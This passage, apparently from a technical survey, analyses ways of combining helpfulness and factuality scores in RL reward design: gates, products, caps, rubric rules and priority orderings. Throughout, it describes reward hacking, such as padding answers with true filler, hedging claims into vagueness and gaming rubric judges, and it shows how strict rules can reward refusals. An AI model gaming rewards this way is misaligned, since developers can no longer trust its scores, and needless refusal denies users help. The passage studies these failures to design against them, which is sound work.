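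The step becomes a serious problem if a developer uses the same switch for factuality with a strict threshold. Suppose an answer's reward is h if at least 95 per cent of its claims are correct, and otherwise the share of claims that are correct. Answer B, with 22 correct claims out of 24, fails the test but gets 0.92, more than the 0.80 for the error-free answer A. In Llama 2, failing scores could not exceed 0.15, which kept most of them below the rewards for passing answers. A factuality version needs the same separation. If failing answers get a tenth of their share of correct claims, B gets 0.09, slightly less than the refusal gets, and an answer with ten false claims out of 24 gets 0.06.

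## Graded gates: multiplying helpfulness by a factuality score

A graded gate preserves differences between flawed answers without switching from one score to another. It multiplies the helpfulness reward by a factuality score, s, between 0 and 1:

reward = s × h.

An answer without detected errors has s = 1 and keeps all of its helpfulness reward. Errors lower s, so a flawed answer keeps only a fraction of it. If s can only be 0 or 1, the rule becomes the hard gate.

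When the reward is s × h, raising the factuality score s increases the reward by h times the change in s, and raising the helpfulness score h increases it by s times the change in h. If an answer has an h of 0.9 and an s of 0.2, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising h by 0.1 adds only 0.02. An accurate but unhelpful answer gains more from becoming more helpful. In a weighted sum, a given improvement in one score adds the same amount to the reward regardless of the other score.

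### Choosing the factuality score

The product alone doesn't determine how strict the rule is, because that depends on how s responds to errors. One choice is the share of claims that are correct. Another starts at 1 and halves with each error. For the four answers in the running example, still with a perfect verifier, they give very different results. (A refusal makes no claims, so its share of correct claims is undefined. The table sets it to 1.)

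| Answer | Errors | h | Reward, s = share correct | Advantage | Reward, s halved per error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.24 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| B | 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.32 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.46 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

If the factuality score is the share of correct claims, B still beats A, and training reinforces B most strongly. Each of B's two errors lowers its reward by only h/24, or about 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 penalty per error with which the weighted sum also ranked B first. If each error instead halves the score, B's first error lowers its reward by 0.475 and the second by another 0.24. B then ranks below the short answer C but above the refusal, whereas the hard gate put it below both.

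Halving is stricter than this comparison requires. If each error multiplies s by a factor q, an answer with k errors has s = q^k, and A overtakes B once q is below about 0.92, which means each error removes slightly more than 8 per cent of the reward. In general, an answer with k errors beats an error-free one only if its helpfulness is more than 1/q^k times as high. The graded gate therefore compares ratios of helpfulness, whereas the weighted sum compares differences. At q = 0.5, B would need more than four times A's helpfulness to win, which the scale doesn't allow.

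### How long answers dilute errors

A model can also raise its share of correct claims without correcting anything. If B adds 24 true claims that contribute nothing and h stays the same, its share rises from 22/24 to 46/48 and its reward from 0.87 to 0.91. This padding raises the reward unless the helpfulness judge lowers h by at least about 4 per cent. In the earlier example, where ten true generalities were added to an answer with five errors in ten claims, h would have to fall by a third to cancel the gain.

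A claim that adds nothing to h therefore still raises the average reward if it is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. When s depends only on the number of errors, adding true claims of this kind does not change s.

Even when the factuality score is the share of correct claims, multiplying it by helpfulness discourages replies that are all filler better than adding the two does. The reply about Diego Suarez that Amatya and colleagues described said nothing about him and scored 0.93 on precision. If a judge gave it a helpfulness score h of 0.10, the product would be 0.09, while a sum would still include the 0.93. Padding around a useful answer is harder to prevent, because it may hardly change h.

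*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding in the definition of precision, which favours content that is both necessary and factually correct. It combines this precision with coverage of a checklist, using a weighted harmonic mean instead of a product. With equal weights, the formula is

2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

At a precision of 0.1 and full coverage, the harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the product and 0.55 for the ordinary average. High coverage can't make up for very low precision under either the harmonic mean or the product. The harmonic mean also gives more reward for improving the lower score, and that reward grows as the gap between the scores widens.

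### Strictness and answer length

Counting errors stops dilution but makes long answers riskier, though less so than the hard gate does. Suppose again that each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false. With halving, a 20-claim answer with an h of 0.80 earns 0.48 on average, and a 6-claim answer with an h of 0.45 earns 0.39. Halving favours the short answer only when the error rate exceeds about 8 per cent, whereas the hard gate favours it above about 4 per cent.

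The threshold for adding a claim also falls between those of the earlier rules. For an answer with an h of 0.80, a claim that is 95 per cent likely to be true has to add about 0.021 to h. The threshold was 0.042 under the hard gate and 0.005 under the weighted sum with w = 0.10.

Unlike the hard gate, halving still distinguishes between answers when every answer in a group contains errors, but the differences shrink quickly as errors increase. Correcting the only error in an answer with an h of 0.95 raises its reward by 0.475, while going from six errors to five raises it by 0.015. With β at 0.1, the smaller gain makes the corrected answer only 16 per cent more likely than the uncorrected one at the KL-regularized optimum, if both are equally likely under the reference model. The main model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would make about six errors in 20 claims at its average error rate,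 so halving would reward it little for correcting just one.

A factor of 0.9 would increase that gain to 0.056, but the first error would then lower the reward by only 0.095. A developer could start training with a mild factor and make it stricter as the model improves. A developer could also set a minimum for the factor. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards good reasoning steps, multiplies the reward by a factor for each kind of flawed step. Each factor equals 1 minus a constant times the share of such steps, and the constant is always below 1, so no single kind of flaw can reduce the reward to zero. The drawback of a minimum in a factuality reward is that a helpful-sounding answer keeps some credit however many errors it contains.

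### Sums and products within a group

GRPO trains on differences from the group mean, so the comparison with a weighted sum has to take that step into account. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, worked this out for a different second signal, the length of an answer. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), multiplies a task reward R by a score S that falls as the answer gets longer. If λ is the weight on S in a sum, an answer's reward differs from the group mean by

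Subtracting the mean from the sum R + λS gives (R − mean R) + λ × (S − mean S). Subtracting the mean from the product R × S gives R × (S − mean S) + mean S × (R − mean R) − covariance of R and S.

The covariance is the same for every answer in the group, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. In the sum, the length score has a fixed weight λ whether the answer succeeds or fails at its task. If every answer fails equally, R doesn't distinguish between them, and the model learns only to be brief. In the product, each answer's R scales its length term, so an answer with an R of zero gets no extra reward for being short.

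The same algebra applies with h in place of R and s in place of S. Suppose two of four answers have an h of 0.80 and two have an h of 0.10, and one answer in each pair contains an error that halves s. The error lowers the product by 0.40 for the helpful answer and 0.05 for the poor one. It lowers a weighted sum with w = 0.25 by 0.25 for both. After division by the group's standard deviation, the product gives a gap of 1.34 within the helpful pair and 0.17 within the poor pair, while the sum gives 0.67 within each. The product therefore concentrates factual training on helpful answers and penalizes errors in poor ones only slightly, as the hard gate does.

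Dividing by the standard deviation removes part of this effect, however. If all four answers have an h of 0.10 and two contain an error, their products differ from the other two by only 0.05, but the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1, as it does under the sum. Li, Lou and colleagues conclude that length control is weak when task rewards are low. That holds when answers in the same group have different task rewards, but not when the whole group is equally poor, unless the task reward is exactly zero or the algorithm omits the division.

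Neither rule guarantees that an accurate answer receives a positive advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage when other rewards are included in the sum, as happened to answer C in the weighted sum. Li, Lou and colleagues find a similar limit for products: when nearly every answer in a group earns the maximum task reward, the longest of them cannot get a positive advantage, however weak the length penalty. They use the strongest penalty that almost always gives a top-scoring answer of average length an advantage of at least zero, and they discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum.

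### Experiments on length and factual support

Li, Lou and colleagues compared sums and products in training. With a sum, responses quickly got shorter and task reward fell at every weight they tried, whereas task reward kept improving with the product. They also tested a gated sum for chat training, which applied the length penalty only to answers whose task reward, a continuous score from a preference model, exceeded a threshold. Every threshold gave a lower task reward than training without a length penalty, and responses became shorter than the original model's. They attribute this to the jump at the threshold, where a slightly better answer incurs the penalty.

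The full method also did well against ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 60.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from 57.1 with ordinary GRPO, while using 7,923 tokens per answer instead of 11,079. In chat training, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 90.6, while using about 1,180 tokens per answer instead of about 2,340. On the code benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO (41.6 against 42.4). These scores reflect the whole method, including its adjustment to the group's average length, so the direct comparison of sums and products is better evidence for multiplication.

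These experiments all concern length, so they bear on factuality only by analogy. A nearly empty answer gets the best length score, and it also gets a perfect factuality score if s measures only errors. Adding s to the helpfulness score would therefore reward empty answers, while multiplying the two would not. Unlike an exact token count, however, a verifier's score is sometimes wrong. False claims are also always a fault, whereas an answer may be long for good reason.

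The closest work on factuality favours soft sums. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues write that multiplying checklist coverage by factual support weakens performance on tasks unlike the training prompts, much as rewarding support alone does. But they report no separate results for such a product. Their support signal is also all-or-nothing, so the product would be a hard gate, and its failure would be weak evidence about how a graded s would perform.

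They do report that rewarding only the absence of unsupported sentences raised the share of fully supported answers on Qwen3-4B from 21 to 41 per cent, but coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33 and the win rate on creative writing fell from 21 to 11 per cent. An equally weighted sum of support and coverage raised coverage to 0.48 but left only 26 per cent of answers fully supported. On the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same sum worked much better: 50 per cent of answers were fully supported and coverage was 0.46, compared with 51 per cent and 0.16 for support alone. A graded product would have to improve on that result to justify replacing the sum.

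### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI has used a graded gate for safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer instead of deciding from the request whether to comply or refuse. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 and produced by a separate reward model. The safety score is 0 for severe or definite violations of the content policy and takes intermediate values for borderline ones.

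The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, so an answer that withholds dangerous details can score well by explaining why and offering a safe alternative. The reward model therefore gives a good refusal a much higher h than answer D's 0.10. In the hard-gate example where the model at first refuses once in a thousand attempts, raising the refusal's h from 0.10 to 0.50 would increase refusals at the optimum from 0.3 to 13 per cent. A factuality reward could likewise give more credit to an answer that states what the model can't answer and suggests where to look.

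Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same set-up, except that one received the new training and the other refusal training. They sampled four answers from each model to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new training made answers safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and kept safety similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. In a separate human evaluation of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers judged the new model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 per cent.

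The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training. This is consistent with using a score that falls with severity, but the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the new training also changed the example answers that the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. The results show that multiplying the scores can work in a production model, but not that it works better than adding them.

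A factuality score could use a similar severity scale. Halving penalizes all errors equally, but s could instead fall to nearly zero for a wrong drug dose and only to 0.9 for a wrong middle name. The verifier would then have to find each error and judge how serious it is.

### Extras that count only when the answer is correct

A product gives accuracy no reward of its own. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about his own training runs, uses a form that does:

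reward = accuracy + gate(accuracy) × extras.

He trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. He measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is based on word overlap with a known answer. The additional reward terms rewarded claims grounded in the search results and penalized excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

Verma first added these terms together. At about step 1,000 the training score was around 0.50 and grounding around 88 per cent, but the share of exactly correct answers on test questions had fallen to 19.9 per cent, from 26.8 at step 500. The model was earning the extra rewards without answering correctly. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as responses grew uncontrollably long. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the problem was adding the terms, because any choice of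 weights would still have rewarded good behaviour in a wrong answer.

The revised reward multiplies the extras by a gate, F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so an answer must be at least partly correct to get any credit for grounding. The gate also reduces the penalties, so a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for repeating searches.

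Verma argues that the gate should be smooth so that the reward remains differentiable. GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward, so it doesn't need this property. In practice, a smooth gate helps because partly correct answers still earn different amounts. If F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt, even a smooth gate gives almost no credit for helpfulness, so Verma recommends imitation training or partial credit first.

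The evidence for the gate is limited. In a later run without it, the model did worse but did not collapse, so the gate seems to have improved learning but not to have been essential for stability. Two evaluations of the final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of about 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

Applying the formula to long answers also changes the reward for a refusal. In Verma's task, a refusal has no overlap with the known answer, so its accuracy is zero. If s is instead the share of correct claims and a refusal gets an s of 1, the formula s + gate(s) × h gives 1.58 to A (the accurate answer), 1.54 to B, 1.33 to C and 1.07 to D (the refusal). A now beats B, although it lost under the plain product with the same s. But D gets two thirds of A's reward, compared with an eighth under the product. A developer who wants to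 reward accuracy separately therefore needs an accuracy measure on which an empty answer can't score well.

### Adding logarithms instead of multiplying

A sum can behave like a product if it adds logarithms. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a rule for preference models of the common Bradley–Terry type. In these models, the difference between two answers' scores, passed through the logistic function σ, gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other. For each quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, the developer chooses a reference answer that is good enough. The transformed reward is

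log σ(score − reference score),

which is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues treat this as the probability, P, that the answer is good.

Adding the transformed rewards for two qualities gives log P₁ + log P₂ = log(P₁ × P₂). If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, P₁ × P₂ is the probability that the answer is good in both respects, so the sum acts like a logical AND. Substituting it into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives

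trained probability ∝ reference probability × (P₁ × P₂)^(1/β).

Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of the two qualities, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores, which are log-odds, have equal sums because the second answer's near-certainty on one quality makes up for its weakness on the other. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. At a β of 1, the transformed sum therefore makes the first answer about 1.8 times as likely as the second, if both are equally likely under the reference model.

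Adding log s and log h ranks answers exactly as s × h does, but it changes the differences in reward between them, which affect training. For example, a refusal might have an s of 1 and an h of 0.10, and an invented answer an s of 0.001 and an h of 0.95. At a β of 1, again assuming equal reference probabilities, the product reward makes the refusal only 1.1 times as likely as the invented answer, while the sum of logarithms makes it about 105 times as likely. The product can't fall below zero, but log s has no lower limit, so the sum penalizes an almost certainly false answer much more heavily.

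If s halves with each error, log s falls by 0.69 each time. The combined reward becomes log h − 0.69 × number of errors, which is the original weighted sum with helpfulness on a logarithmic scale. The penalty for each error no longer shrinks when the answer is unhelpful or already contains an error. However, a score of zero gives minus infinity, so the developer has to set a minimum. Even then, one extremely low score can dominate a group's mean and standard deviation, leaving little difference between the other answers' advantages.

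Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transformation on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a small PaLM 2 model. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores at nine weights and counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum produced successful answers more often at a given distance from the starting model. It also did better when they skipped reinforcement learning and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled answers, so the gain didn't depend on how well training optimized the reward. It also made the two scores more balanced.

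The reference answer matters as much as the logarithm. In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt gave worse results than using the raw score. Improvement above the reference adds little reward, so the reference level largely determines how much each score counts, as weights do in an ordinary sum. The independence assumption can also fail for factuality. If the helpfulness judge marks an answer down for the same false claim that the verifier detects, the sum counts that error twice.

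A verifier that checks claims doesn't produce a Bradley–Terry score, so a developer could instead use its estimated probability that the whole answer is free of errors. At a β of 1, the optimum would then be a soft version of Dymetman's filtered model, keeping each answer in proportion to its chance of being both accurate and helpful. This would bring back the hard gate's preference for short answers, and a smaller β would strengthen it. At a β of 0.5, the factuality term is the square of the pass rate, so the earlier rates of 36 per cent for 20 claims and 74 per cent for six become 0.13 and 0.54.

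## Caps that tighten with each detected error

A gate scales down an answer's helpfulness reward when the verifier finds an error. An error cap leaves that reward alone and limits how high the total can go:

reward = min(h, c(k)),

where k is the number of errors the verifier detects and c(k), the cap, falls as k rises. A simple choice is c(k) = 1 − 0.2k, which reaches zero at the fifth error and stays there. With a perfect verifier, the four answers in the running example score as follows.

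| Answer | Errors | h | Cap | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.31 |
| B | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.11 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.39 |

The cap ranks B below A but above the short answer and the refusal, whereas the hard gate ranked B last. Training still makes B more likely, because its reward of 0.60 is above the group mean. B's advantage would be negative only if its cap were below 0.45, the average of the other three rewards, which would require each error to lower the cap by more than 0.275. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the KL-regularized optimum gives A a probability of about 86 per cent and B about 12 per cent.

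### Free errors and wasted helpfulness

For up to five errors, the rule is equivalent to

reward = 1 − max(1 − h, 0.2k).

The first term is the helpfulness the answer lacks, and the second is the penalty for its errors. The cap subtracts only the larger of the two, while a reward that deducts the same amount per error, h − 0.2k, subtracts both.

If an answer's helpfulness h is below its cap, further errors don't reduce its reward until the cap falls below h. C could add two false claims without losing any reward, and a third would lower its reward by only 0.05. An answer as unhelpful as the refusal could contain four without penalty. A hard gate also penalizes errors in poor answers only lightly, but a cap may not penalize them at all, even when the error is a wrong drug dose. Many false alarms have no effect on the reward for the same reason.

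The incentives reverse at the cap. Raising B's helpfulness from 0.95 to 1 adds nothing to the reward, while correcting one error adds 0.20. Correcting the other then adds 0.15, and helpfulness limits the reward again.

The deduction is a weighted sum, so extra helpfulness can offset errors, whereas an answer already at its cap gains nothing from being more helpful. But with the cap, a weak answer can earn more reward by adding false claims that make it more helpful, even when the deduction would penalize the change. If two false claims raise C's helpfulness from 0.45 to 0.55, its reward rises by 0.10 with the cap but falls by 0.30 with the deduction.

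The switch between the two regimes also affects whether the model should include a doubtful claim. An error-free answer with an h of 0.80 can add one without risk, because a single error lowers the cap only to 0.80. If the answer already has one error, another true claim adds nothing to the reward and a false one lowers it by 0.20. It is uncertain in advance which case applies. For a 20-claim answer with an independent 5 per cent error rate, a claim that is 95 per cent likely to be true has to add about 0.019 to h to be worth including on average. That is close to the 0.021 required when each error halves the factuality score.

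GRPO loses either the helpfulness signal or the error signal when the answers in a group are all above their caps or all below them. If all the answers have two errors and an h above 0.60, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from their differences in helpfulness. If all are below their caps, their errors don't affect the reward. This second case is most likely early in training, when answers are least helpful.

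A developer can make the cap drop further at the first error, for example to 0.5, and then by 0.1 for each further error. The first error then lowers the reward for every answer with a helpfulness score h above 0.5. Also subtracting a small amount per error, such as 0.02, would make every error lower the reward until it reaches zero.

### Error counts and error rates

A cap based on the number of errors is stricter on longer answers. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a 100-claim answer contains five errors on average, enough to bring the cap to zero. The rule is fairly lenient on answers of moderate length. At the same error rate, the 20-claim answer with an h of 0.80 earns 0.73 on average, against 0.45 for the 6-claim answer with an h of 0.45. The short answer earns more only when the error rate exceeds about 14 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the hard gate and 8 per cent under halving.

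In the main model of Chen and colleagues at Meta, 32 per cent of claims were still unsupported. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only about 18 per cent of 20-claim answers would have fewer than five errors and earn any reward. About a fifth of groups of eight answers would then contain no answer with a positive reward. Under the hard gate, nearly every group would contain none.

A cap based on the error rate removes the disadvantage that a count cap creates for long answers. Suppose the cap is 1 minus five times the share of claims that are wrong, which matches the count cap for an answer of 25 claims. B, with two errors in 24 claims, has a cap of 0.58. But if B adds 24 true but useless claims, its cap rises to 0.79.

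The helpfulness judge gives little protection against padding here. Even if the padding lowered B's helpfulness from 0.95 to 0.79, B's reward would still rise by 0.21. If the reward were helpfulness times the share of correct claims, a fall in helpfulness of just over 4 per cent would cancel the gain from the same padding. A rate cap therefore gives the model a strong incentive to add the kind of filler that Amatya and colleagues found in biographies when its answer is at the cap. Under a count cap, filler can't raise the reward of an answer already at its cap.

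Count caps can be too lenient with short answers. An answer with three claims, all false, has a count cap of 0.40, so it can keep a moderate reward. The rate cap gives it zero. Taking the lower of the two caps limits the reward for both short false answers and padding. B would start at 0.58, and padding could raise it only to 0.60. The count cap would still put long answers at a disadvantage. A developer could instead divide the number of errors by a length fixed in advance for each prompt, such as the number of claims in a good reference answer. Padding wouldn't change that length, and prompts that need long answers would allow more errors.

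### Caps weighted by severity

The cap can also fall by a different amount for each kind of error, say 0.8 for a wrong drug dose and 0.05 for a wrong middle name. If these amounts add up, ten wrong middle names lower the cap from 1 to 0.50. Alternatively, each error can set its own ceiling, and the lowest ceiling applies to the whole answer. Ten wrong middle names then leave the cap at 0.95, but once a wrong dose has set it at 0.20, less serious errors don't lower it further.

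*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, uses an error rate that weights errors by severity. The method looks for errors where the model's caption differs from a reference caption. In one version of the reward, a caption earns 1 if it has no errors on those differences and 0 if it makes an error of the highest severity on every one. Because a model can also reduce its detected errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B", the method penalizes vague phrases beyond an allowance that depends on length. An error cap would need a similar safeguard, because when an answer is at its cap, making a false claim too vague to check raises the cap and therefore the reward, even if the answer becomes somewhat less helpful.

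*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* offers some evidence for weighting specific faults in customer-support answers. Its earlier reward included a general score for following the company's rules. The team replaced this score with ten specific checks, derived from an expert review of 674 answers and weighted between 0.1 and 0.5. The new penalty also covered failures to address the customer's need. The share of text answers flagged for hallucinations fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent, while the share of requests that the agent answered in text rose from 78.2 to 89.3 per cent. The checks, weights and added penalty all changed together, so the weights may not explain the gain. The penalty also multiplied the reward instead of capping it.

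### A cap on overall support

No published training run appears to lower a cap with each factual error, so the account above is a derivation. The nearest evidence comes from rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks in each answer.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use the most similar rule, for medical questions:

reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + quality) / 2.

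Here support is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the evidence backs the answer's claims as a whole, including claims that no criterion covers. An answer with a rubric score of 0.90 and support of 0.60 can earn at most 0.60. The judge scores overall support instead of counting errors, so the rule probably behaves more like a rate cap. The quality score is the lowest of relevance, coherence and concision, so padding can still lower the reward of an answer at the cap. Fan and Yoon also add a reward, with a weight of 0.3, for facts that a small model can recover from the answer. This reward isn't capped, so it can offset some unsupported claims.

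Below the cap, the reward depends on a rubric score that may be wrong. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked correct and removed the content that a criterion required. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82 per cent of the edited answers whose originals it had credited, and GPT-5.4-mini did the same for 70 per cent. They therefore score each criterion as the lowest of three judgements: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports that content.

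Qwen3-4B trained with the full method scored 13.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, compared with 10.6 for the ordinary GRPO training algorithm. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Fan and Yoon used as a baseline, scored slightly higher than the full method, at 13.3. Removing the support cap and the extra checks on each criterion lowered the full method's score by 1.2 points. On questions about dental X-rays, the same change lowered a related vision model's score by 2.6 points, from 26.4. These tests removed the cap and the checks together and used one training run per setting, so they don't show what the cap contributed.

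### Zero reward after a failed essential criterion

A cap can also tolerate one minor fault and then drop straight to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use this design for questions about images. Their rubrics contain essential criteria, which any sound answer must meet, and additional ones. The content reward is the weighted sum of all the criterion scores, but it becomes zero if the answer

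- fails one essential criterion, with a score below 0.5; or
- only partly meets two essential criteria, with scores from 0.5 up to but not including 1.

An answer can therefore keep its weighted sum with one partly met essential criterion, but extra detail can't make up for a failed one. This rule also removes the reward when the answer leaves out something essential, unlike the veto in *V-Rubrics*, which responds to listed pitfalls.

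Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each group of answers before applying the thresholds. If all the scores on a criterion are above a set threshold but differ, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria could therefore lose its whole reward if the other answers score 1 on both. If all the scores are below the threshold but differ, the highest becomes 0.5. The best answer in a weak group can then keep some reward, which makes it less common for every answer in a group to earn zero.

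Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on three datasets and compared their reward with one for verifiable final answers. With their reward, the average scores on 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 for the three datasets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the other reward. The untrained model scored 73.5. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

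Yu and colleagues' ablation tests only the model that scores the criteria. By default, this model extracts values such as numbers and names from an answer, and a program compares them with the correct ones. Without the program, accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed (95.3 per cent against 95.0), but undeserved credit rose from 11.5 to 15.1 per cent on answers that never stated a conclusion, and from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent on answers written to fool the scorer. They did not train a version without the rule that sets the reward to zero, so the benchmark gains could instead come from the more detailed criteria, the rescaling or the more reliable scoring.

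### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has better controls because it keeps the criteria fixed and changes how they combine. Its method, ProRubric, groups a medical checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five weighted dimensions, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where the patient should go. A dimension counts toward the reward only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a fault named in a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. The reward adds the dimensions together, so an answer with such a fault can still earn credit in the others. *RUBAS* (2026) applies a similar rule to the safety of AI agents. Violating one strict criterion gives a whole dimension a penalty score, and the reward averages the dimensions.

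Each failed dimension lowers the highest reward the answer can earn. With four equal dimensions, one failure caps the reward at 0.75 and two cap it at 0.50. Additional faults in a dimension that has already failed do not lower the cap further.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and scored its medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the checklist for its question. Appropriateness measures how well it meets criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. Scores for trained models are averages over three runs.

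| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
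| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. Neither tripling the weight of critical criteria nor shortening the answers helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that the way criteria are combined matters. On Qwen3-8B, training on the sum gave an appropriateness score of 29.5, while ProRubric gave 45.8.

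The case for a strict rule within each dimension is much weaker. Partial credit did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by only 2.3 points, although the ablation left some of their wording in place. Merging everything into one dimension gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of groups, much as a hard gate does when every answer fails. Keeping the weighted sum and adding one criterion for a direct, suitable answer raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, but that criterion closely resembles what the doctors' criteria measure.

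A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts shows how the incentives changed. On a 100-point scale, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points and ProRubric's reward by 2.2. Adding a needless high-risk test left the sum almost unchanged but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. But deleting the most important advice lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points, compared with a change of about one point for a harmless paraphrase. Many of these answers may already have failed the relevant dimension, in which case deleting the advice could not lower their reward further.

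ProRubric's appropriateness score also remained well below the untrained model's. A KL penalty narrowed the gap. With β at 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. Without the penalty, ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to adding scores across dimensions, which still rewards extra material. An answer with a dangerous error in one dimension loses that dimension's weight but can still earn full credit in all the others.

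## Strict priority: factuality first, helpfulness second

A priority ordering ranks answers by factuality and uses helpfulness only to break ties, so no amount of helpfulness makes up for a factual error. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter and then by second letter when the first letters match.

If factuality is measured by the number of errors, the four answers in the running example rank A, C, D, B. The first three contain no errors, so they rank by helpfulness. B is the most helpful of the four, but it ranks last, below a refusal, because two of its 24 claims are wrong.

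The hard gate produces the same order here, but it assigns every failing answer the same reward. The priority ordering ranks an answer with one error above an answer with five, so the model can still learn from the ranking when every answer in a group contains errors.

### Ranking answers and ranking policies

A developer can apply the ordering to single answers or to whole policies. A policy is a model's probability of giving each possible answer. One policy outranks another if, on average, it makes fewer errors, or makes the same number and is more helpful.

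These two uses can favour different behaviour. Take the 6-claim answer from the earlier examples, with an h of 0.45 and an independent 5 per cent chance of error in each claim. It has no errors 74 per cent of the time, and in those cases it beats a refusal because it is more helpful. But a policy of always giving such answers averages 0.3 errors per answer, while a policy of always refusing averages none, so refusing ranks first. Under strict priority over policies, even a model that makes one error in a million answers ranks below a model that always refuses.

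GRPO compares sampled answers, so it can use a ranking of answers directly. Most of the theory concerns policies.

### Why no single score reproduces the order

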